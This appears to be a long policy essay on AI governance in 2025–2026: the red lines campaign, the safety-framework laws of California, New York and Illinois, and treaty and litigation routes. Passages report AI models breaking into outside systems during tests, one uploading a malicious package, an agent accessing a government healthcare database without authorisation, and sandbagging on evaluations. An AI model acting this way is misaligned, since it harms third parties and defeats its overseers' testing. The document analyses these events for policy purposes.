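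The companies fit the sequence poorly. Instead of denying the danger, several of the largest were asking for a slowdown by mid-September 2026, as Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported. They talk as though the norm already had prescriptive status, but they keep building. Because these companies agree that the risk exists, campaigners can shame them only by showing that they are doing less than their own description of the risk requires.

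The companies' offers look more like tactical concessions. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes developers that resist third-party oversight but accept voluntary commitments that help them look responsible, such as letting others test their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had backed an earlier statement that AI risk should be a global priority, but neither signed the appeal for binding red lines.

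The Paris Call fits this pattern. Stanciuc reported CeSIA's complaint that it is too weak. That complaint was predictable, since CeSIA helps run the red lines campaign, but the text does let each developer decide how much risk is too much.

Concessions helped in Chile because people inside the country could use them. A company's closest equivalent to a domestic opposition is its staff. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. According to the red lines organisers, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their own firms to uphold the same limits. The spiral model does not account for this situation, in which campaigners want a company to keep a limit and its home government wants the limit removed.

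### The red lines campaign and its deadline

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international agreement, at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed it by then. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) names three organisers: CeSIA, the policy group The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The website now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed as an individual.

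The signatories wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' timetable was slower. States might endorse some initial lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would open them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty at the end of the year, and no red lines would have been in operation.

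Less than four weeks before the red lines appeal's deadline, governments have not agreed on any red line. The closest they have come is the mention of capability thresholds in the Call for Control. In the Élysée text of the Paris Call, the signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, but do not mention the red lines appeal. Britain now wants to take AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), so the next serious attempt at agreement falls after the deadline.

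Keck and Sikkink distinguish five kinds of influence a network can have. It can put an issue on the agenda, change what governments say, change procedures, change policy, and finally change behaviour. The red lines organisers have put their issue on the agenda and partly changed what governments say. Within six months they held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty, and they presented their case at the Security Council. Participants at every workshop raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

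The campaign's organizers never chose the red lines themselves. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, defended this against a critic who thought that the choice of lines was the whole question. Segerie wrote that naming one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project" and that even the core team was unsure of the wording. He was probably right that naming one would have threatened the coalition. But as Transformer noted, a smaller group, including senior Chinese scientists, had named its lines a year earlier. They included autonomous replication, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

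Vagueness makes campaigning harder, because campaigners cannot accuse anyone of breaking a rule that nobody has defined. The landmine campaigners had about as much time, but they could state their rule in one sentence from the start. Companies' own thresholds are not yet a substitute, because they differ. The organisers point out on the funding site Manifund that OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration of AI research, while Anthropic's is twofold.

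### Why some causes never find a champion

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter studied serious harms that never attract a large campaign. She found that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross for weapons. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats take an issue seriously when these organisations adopt it, while issues they decline usually fail to attract a large campaign, however bad the harm. Their staff consider the evidence, but also whether the issue fits their mandate, who else is promoting it and whether it would strain relations with allies.

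A small committee of academics began arguing for limits on autonomous weapons in 2009 and made little headway. Human Rights Watch published a report on the weapons in late 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. The harm was still almost entirely a forecast, so a large campaign can form before much harm has occurred. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war. In both cases, though, people could immediately picture the injury.

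Most of the organisations that signed the red lines appeal work on AI or digital policy. Neither Amnesty International nor Human Rights Watch signed it. By Carpenter's reasoning, their absence should worry the organisers at least as much as that of the missing chief executives. But AI safety reached heads of government anyway, helped by famous scientists and the companies' own warnings, advantages that few of the causes in her book had.

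The movement's demands also differ. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a letter seeking a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) lists signers as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Pause IA wants a treaty to stop the race, and CeSIA wants red lines. The leaders at the UN in 2026 could welcome the general concern and promise less than any of these groups had asked for. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals but pressed for practical solutions.

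### Do the break-ins shorten the causal chain?

Until 2026, campaigners warning about frontier AI described a long chain of events in which a company trains a model, the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, somebody misuses it or loses control of it, and people die. A sceptic could dispute every step, and most of the steps had not yet happened.

The incidents of that summer are much easier to explain, because a company's test led directly to a break-in on an outsider's computer, and the companies themselves supplied the evidence. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package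 to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The timing suggests that this mattered. In September 2025, a long list of laureates asked for action during the UN's annual session, and no group of leaders responded with a declaration. In September 2026, more than twenty leaders issued one, and they cited the break-ins near the top. The comparison is rough, because company insiders were also raising the alarm by then and the leaders' text was milder than the laureates'.

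The incidents meet only half of Keck and Sikkink's condition, because nobody was physically hurt. The victims were organisations with security teams, and the immediate cause was a badly configured test, which a company can fix without accepting any limit on what it builds. If governments had already adopted a red line against autonomous cyberattacks, campaigners could at least have asked whether these cases crossed it.

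Harm to children from chatbots comes closer to meeting the full condition. When the red lines organisers launched their appeal, they pointed to recent suicides linked to AI, where both the victim and the product's maker can be identified. G7 leaders, including the American president, have moved furthest on this kind of harm. Their 2026 texts include commitments on safety by design for minors, age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated abuse images, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. On other AI issues, they mainly discussed supply chains, infrastructure and incident sharing.

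Keck and Sikkink would have expected campaigns to succeed on child safety, but another explanation is that protecting children is popular and costs frontier developers little. Either way, that success may not carry over to testing for loss of control, which threatens people in general rather than an identifiable group.

### Pressing the company that promised most

The Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group, took a more direct approach on 18 November 2026, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety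 researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than a thousand signatures by 24 November.

This is accountability politics with some leverage added. Anthropic is socially vulnerable because it had built its reputation on caution, and materially vulnerable for a few months because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can lower a company's valuation, which Norway cannot do. However, the statement is under three weeks old, and Anthropic has not restored the commitment it dropped.

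The dropped commitment also shows a weakness in applying the spiral model to companies. Chile's ratification of the torture convention bound later governments, and Chilean judges could cite it, but a company's management can drop a voluntary promise by changing the document. If campaigners then punish the firm that promised most, its competitors may conclude that it should not have made the promise. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, so campaigners cannot quote its shutdown pledge against them.

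## How did the duty to publish a safety framework move from company policy into law?

Publishing a safety framework, one of the six duties, was a promise that companies could drop until legislators in three American states made it a legal requirement. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by July 2026 the governors of California, New York and Illinois had signed laws requiring the largest developers to have one. Many of the drafts, committee papers and lobbying letters are public, so readers can check whether each step caused the next or merely came before it.

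### From company policy to Seoul

Anthropic called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and specify the safeguards that apply once a model crosses a threshold.

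Companies wrote these safety frameworks under pressure from governments. In July 2023 the White House got seven companies to promise safety testing, and before the Bletchley Park summit that November, British ministers asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Nobody knows how many frameworks the companies would have written without that pressure.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and a company that could not keep a model below them promised not to develop or deploy it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, suggests that the text probably resulted from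 weeks of negotiation with the companies. The text's resemblance to existing company policies supports that view. Signing changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was a new commitment for Samsung and the Emirati company G42.

### California tries twice

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced his first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and it already required developers to write a safety protocol. He could have taken the idea from the company frameworks of 2023, but not from the Seoul summit, which was held three months after he introduced the bill.

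The bill went far beyond those frameworks, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It would have required developers to use an outside auditor and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat offences.

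Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, but he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols. He then asked academics and policy experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), published the following June, proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they do and others check it.

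Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put part of that advice into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a safety framework. The company must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law does not prescribe any threshold or test. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

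The main legal change is that California's attorney general can now sue a large developer for penalties if it breaks its own framework. Before 2026, a company that did so risked little beyond embarrassment.

The evidence that company practice led to this law is unusually direct. Legislators wrote in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. Senator Scott Wiener's office told reporters in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic supported the bill in a letter to the Assembly committee because it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

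All three had reasons to describe the bill this way. A sponsor whose last bill was vetoed wants the next one to look modest, and a company welcomes the suggestion that its existing practices are good enough to become law. Anthropic gave another motive in the same letter, writing that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A developer that already publishes a framework loses little when its rivals have to publish one too.

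The evidence for Seoul's own contribution is weaker. In the findings, California's legislators credit Newsom's working group and mention no summit. The commitments probably helped indirectly, by giving more than a dozen companies a deadline for publishing a framework. When the legislators called frameworks an industry best practice, that was a fair description, whereas in early 2024 they could have pointed to only a few firms that had one.

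### What legislators cut from SB 53

SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions in early September 2025, through amendments that the Assembly committee's staff said were made to satisfy opponents. The amendments dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For the smallest company now subject to the heavier duties, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

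A technical amendment that limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm may matter more than the fines. Under the enacted text, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. The break-ins that alarmed governments in the summer of 2026 physically injured nobody, so California's law apparently did not require developers to report them unless a model deceived its developer in the process or the damage exceeded a billion dollars.

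The state also has no routine way to check whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York copies California's text

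New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version of the act resembled the vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. It required an annual independent audit, banned the deployment of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million.

Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the technology industry had lobbied her. She signed the original bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the audit, the deployment ban and the whistleblower section, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.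 They also replaced the "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework", as in California.

New York copied parts of California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It also repeats a clause saying that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, which two legislatures are unlikely to have thought of separately.

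New York's drafters even seem to have copied a cross-reference that no longer fits. Both states require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and both exempt those summaries from public-records requests. California's law puts this duty in its transparency section, so the exemption refers to that section. New York's drafters moved the duty to the reporting section, but their exemption still refers to the transparency section.

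In this case, copying made the law weaker. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the benchmark and bills in other states quickly moved towards it. A governor who wanted fewer duties had a credible substitute in SB 53, which another Democrat had already signed in the state where much of the industry is based.

New York kept or added a few provisions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat offence can carry a $3 million penalty. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge developers for its running costs.

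### Illinois adds an auditor

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states. Illinois soon followed. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 made no progress from April 2025 until senators revived it on 7 May 2026. They filed the first of four amendments on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

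Legislators could move that fast partly because they had existing text to work from. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", exactly the definition California uses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of the bill's core duties to the two earlier laws.

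Illinois then restored the independent audit requirement that its predecessors had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a vendor's guide to the law, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Such audits have limits, because a company can faithfully follow a poor framework. CSIS also worries that the fines auditors can face might deter independent researchers, who make up many of the people able to do the work.

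The table below compares the three laws. It lists a 72-hour reporting period for Illinois, based on Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), which describes the signed law. CSIS gives 15 days, probably from an earlier draft.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
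| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York, with an exemption for universities | The same two tiers |
| Publication | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
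| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No section of its own | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

CSIS traces the figure of 10^26 operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model, to an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It did not come from the companies' frameworks. The threshold may leave out most of the industry. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three notable models had passed it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By that count, the law that Anthropic supported did not apply to any Anthropic model. However, outsiders' estimates of training compute are rough, and the law can cover a developer once it starts training a large enough model.

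Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that legislators coordinated the laws, which fits CSIS's report that key state lawmakers had been working together.

### Washington starts with voluntary review

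The federal government took up the subject later, after Anthropic in April 2026 restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring developers to submit such models for government review. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked about releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, issued in June, instead set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

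The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, made agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Two years after Seoul, the federal government was therefore still relying on company promises for testing before release. It could also use compulsion, and on 12 June it used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

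The state laws have already served as a model in Congress. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models has the same core as the state laws. It also includes independent verification organisations, which the federal testing centre would license to audit the developers of large models. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut had recently put this idea into law. In return, the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

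The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that requiring outside assessment would be stricter than the EU's usual rule, which lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. The discussion draft is far from being law, but it builds on a duty that was company policy three years earlier.

### Did the industry write its own rule?

One account of these events, encouraging for people who negotiate soft law, is that companies adopted frameworks voluntarily, Seoul spread the practice, and legislators could then require something the industry had already shown to be possible. The opposition to SB 53 supports this account. In the joint letter quoted by the committee's staff, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained about fines, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and the focus on large companies. They did not object to the idea of publishing a safety framework, which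 by September 2025 these groups, at least, no longer considered worth opposing.

A less encouraging account is that the industry chose the standard. CSIS found that state bills which mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Shutdown requirements, checks on the customers of computing clusters and New York's deployment ban have all been dropped. In mid-2025, while legislators were debating the main state bills, Anthropic published its own model transparency framework and recommended it to them. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that laws of this kind let developers decide which risks are tolerable, even though their own conduct is at issue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

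At Seoul, companies promised to withhold a model if they could not contain its risks, but this promise, their strongest, did not become a general legal duty. Anthropic acted consistently with it when it restricted Mythos, though, as CSIS notes, no authority could have forced it to. California can hold a company to such a promise only while it remains in the company's framework, which the company may change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legislators therefore adopted the industry's practice of disclosure and left release decisions to developers.

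Some of the laws' content did not come from the companies. Neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's model framework requires developers to report incidents to the authorities, but all three laws do. Campaign groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

Industry and government are also hard to separate when the same people move between them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, commented on the draft of the California report and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic. He also worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53. Another contributor to the guide now works at the California office that receives incident reports. CSIS concludes that companies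 and governments developed these rules together, which makes it hard to credit either side with a particular idea.

The two accounts are compatible so far. Company practice explains why the laws contain frameworks and why they passed so easily, and company opposition explains much of what they leave out. But if soft commitments prepare the ground for law, we should expect later laws to add duties that companies never volunteered for, whereas if the industry sets the limit, we should expect them to settle at the level of SB 53. New York moved down to that level. Illinois went above it, although its audits do not begin until 2028 and a federal law could cancel them before then. Congress now has the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills to consider, which a Transformer headline in December 2026 called "The strongest AI bills yet". If one passes with its most demanding parts intact, it will be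 the clearest exception so far to the pattern that CSIS found.

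## How do treaties and court cases bring international norms into national law?

California, New York and Illinois passed their safety-framework laws without a treaty to prompt them. Campaigners for red lines or a pause still want a treaty, because it could commit governments whose legislatures would otherwise do nothing. But a treaty creates obligations between governments, and it may not affect companies until national law changes too. Parliaments usually make that change, but judges sometimes do, and in a few cases they have issued enforceable orders based on non-binding norms.

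### After ratification

Dutch courts can apply some treaties directly, which lawyers call direct effect. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind everyone take effect once the government publishes them, and courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with them. In Britain, by contrast, a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament passes a statute to implement it. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people couldn't enforce its rights directly in British courts until the Human Rights Act came into force in 2000.

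The United States has a mixed system. Its constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished treaties that judges can enforce directly, called self-executing, from treaties that Congress must first implement by statute.

The police never told José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of about fifty others. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this ruling bound the country internationally but that American courts could not enforce it without a statute. President George W. Bush had told the states to comply, but the Court held that he had no power to do so. Texas executed Medellín that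 August.

An AI safety treaty would probably not be self-executing either, because such treaties usually require governments to adopt measures and seldom contain rules a judge could apply to a company. The president would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, then majorities in both houses to pass a law implementing it. A Congress with the votes to pass that law could do so without a treaty.

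### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only binding treaty devoted to AI shows how slowly treaties can bring international norms into national law. The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after its 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe can join (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

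By October 2026, 21 parties had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of its 27 states has signed separately, so the three will have to come mainly from the fifteen other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

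The convention has wide gaps in its coverage of frontier models. Its parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, parties can either apply the convention's principles, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all.

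The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Several duties in the Call for Control and the Paris Call apply to that period, including testing before release and the power to shut a model down during training. The exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that the convention therefore covers the break-ins of 2026, since they happened during tests and some reached other people's data, but no court can hear the argument until the convention is in force.

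Ratifying the convention changed little for the EU. It declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which was already law.

Switzerland is a better test of whether the convention can produce new law. Its constitution is as open to treaties as the Dutch one, and Swiss judges can apply a treaty provision directly if it is clear enough. But the convention mostly requires governments to adopt measures, so Switzerland needs legislation. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the convention, and it asked officials to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes the plan as fine-tuned updates to existing laws rather than a Swiss copy of the AI Act. Swiss officials want rules compatible with the EU's so that Swiss companies can still sell there, but they are wary of the burden. The resulting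 law may well satisfy the convention but include little about the most capable models, because the convention includes little about them.

### Koh's transnational legal process

Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, thinks lawyers who look only at ratification miss most of how international norms enter national law. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) he described a three-step process. First, a state, campaign group or individual confronts a government over its conduct, often in court. This interaction forces someone to interpret the norm that applies. The challenger then tries to have that interpretation internalized, by getting courts to adopt it, officials to write it into policy or the public to regard it as obviously right. Each round makes it a little more awkward for the next government to defy the norm.

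The ICJ ruling that failed to save Medellín helped Osbaldo Torres, another of the Mexicans it covered, who was due to be executed in Oklahoma in May 2004. In Koh's terms, Mexico's case against the United States was the interaction, and the ICJ's reading of the consular treaty was the interpretation. An Oklahoma appeals court then stayed the execution, and the governor commuted the sentence the same day, citing the ICJ, though no statute required him to. The two cases also show a weakness in Koh's theory, which describes how a norm enters a legal system but gives little help in predicting whether the next governor will act like Oklahoma's or Texas's.

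Koh believes that people mostly obey law out of habit. Posner, in *Applying Harold Koh's Transnational Legal Model to Current Human Rights Challenges*, quotes Koh's view that internalized norms are "surprisingly hard to break" and gives Hong Kong in 2021 as an example, because its judges and citizens had kept their habits of legality under pressure from Beijing. Three years later Jonathan Sumption, a British judge, resigned from Hong Kong's highest court and wrote that the rule of law there was profoundly compromised. A determined enough government can apparently break such habits within a few years.

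On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. Four days later, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

In a talk that Harvard Law School reported, Koh had already described one way to begin. During the pandemic, he and other international lawyers started the Oxford Process because official talks on cyberspace had stalled. They wrote short statements of how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure, and more than a hundred specialists signed each one. The UN has since quoted their work, and the group plans to take up AI. Koh argued that governments tend to accept norms that somebody has firmly declared, because "you can't beat something with nothing." For autonomous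 weapons, he suggested a treaty like the landmine ban. It would hold the person who gave final approval to an attack responsible for the result.

The Oxford Process is an easy way to supply an interpretation before a dispute reaches court, but it needs an existing law to interpret. States had long accepted that they must not attack one another's hospitals, whereas they have accepted no comparable rule about how companies train AI models.

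### Urgenda: from a range in a report to a court order

Climate litigation has gone furthest in turning non-binding norms into law. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported that rich countries would have to cut their emissions 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to about two degrees. This range came from models and had no legal force, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to meet its lower end, a 25 per cent cut.

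At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, and at later ones, governments acknowledged the range and urged rich countries to be more ambitious. The Netherlands had planned its own 30 per cent cut until 2011, when it replaced that plan with its share of the EU's 20 per cent target.

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, then sued the state together with nearly 900 citizens. Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of a general interest, so Urgenda did not have to prove that climate change had already injured it. In 2015 the district court in The Hague ruled that the state was negligent and ordered it to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018 on a different ground, the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch judges can apply directly.

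The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court in December 2019. It held that the rights to life and to private and family life require a state to act against a "real and immediate" risk. It also held that a risk can be "immediate" even if the harm is decades away, so long as it directly threatens the people concerned.

The Convention contains no emissions target, so the judges still needed a standard for how much action was enough. They looked for common ground among scientists and governments, including in agreed statements that were not legally binding. They found it in the IPCC's range, which one conference after another had repeated. The state could have justified a smaller cut, but it never explained why it had dropped its own higher target. When the state argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, the judges replied that each country is responsible for its share. They chose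 25 per cent, the lowest figure in the range, because going higher was a matter for politicians, and they left the choice of measures to the government.

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level. A mild winter and the pandemic contributed to the drop, so the court order was only partly responsible.

A similar case about AI could start from the same articles, since every member of the Council of Europe has accepted them, including Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Plaintiffs could show that the Dutch government signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and ask why it had not made testing compulsory. They would have trouble establishing what standard the government had to meet, because neither text contains a number and scientists disagree far more about the likelihood of losing control of AI than about warming.

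In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change, and it used soft law on business and human rights to define that duty, but it found no scientific consensus on a percentage for a single company. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court. An AI developer facing a similar claim would point out that the AI industry has no agreed danger threshold either.

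### The ICJ's climate opinion

In July 2025 the ICJ gave national courts another source to draw on when it issued a unanimous opinion on states' climate obligations. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion after law students from Pacific islands campaigned for years. The Court said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies under their jurisdiction. A state that fails to do so, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act, and may owe reparation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct causal link between that act and the harm. The opinion is advisory, so nobody can enforce it.

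Judges have since used the International Court of Justice (ICJ) opinion on climate change mainly to support duties they found in other law. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on it when it held that Norway must assess the emissions from burning its exported oil before approving new fields, although Norway won the case. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled that the Dutch state had done too little to protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to put binding emissions targets into law. Greenpeace, which brought the case, had cited the ICJ, but the judges based the order on the European Convention on Human Rights.

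The opinion concerns the environment and does not extend to AI, but the general idea behind it is older. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Australia could try this argument against the United States over an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against the leading American developers, includes this incident among its examples. Australia would have to show that American officials knew enough to prevent the intrusion, which was hard to argue before the summer of 2026 and is easier now.

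### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence of negligence

Courts can also enforce a norm without mentioning international law. In most legal systems, a person who carelessly injures somebody must pay damages, and the court has to decide what a careful person would have done. Voluntary standards are obvious evidence of what a careful person would do.

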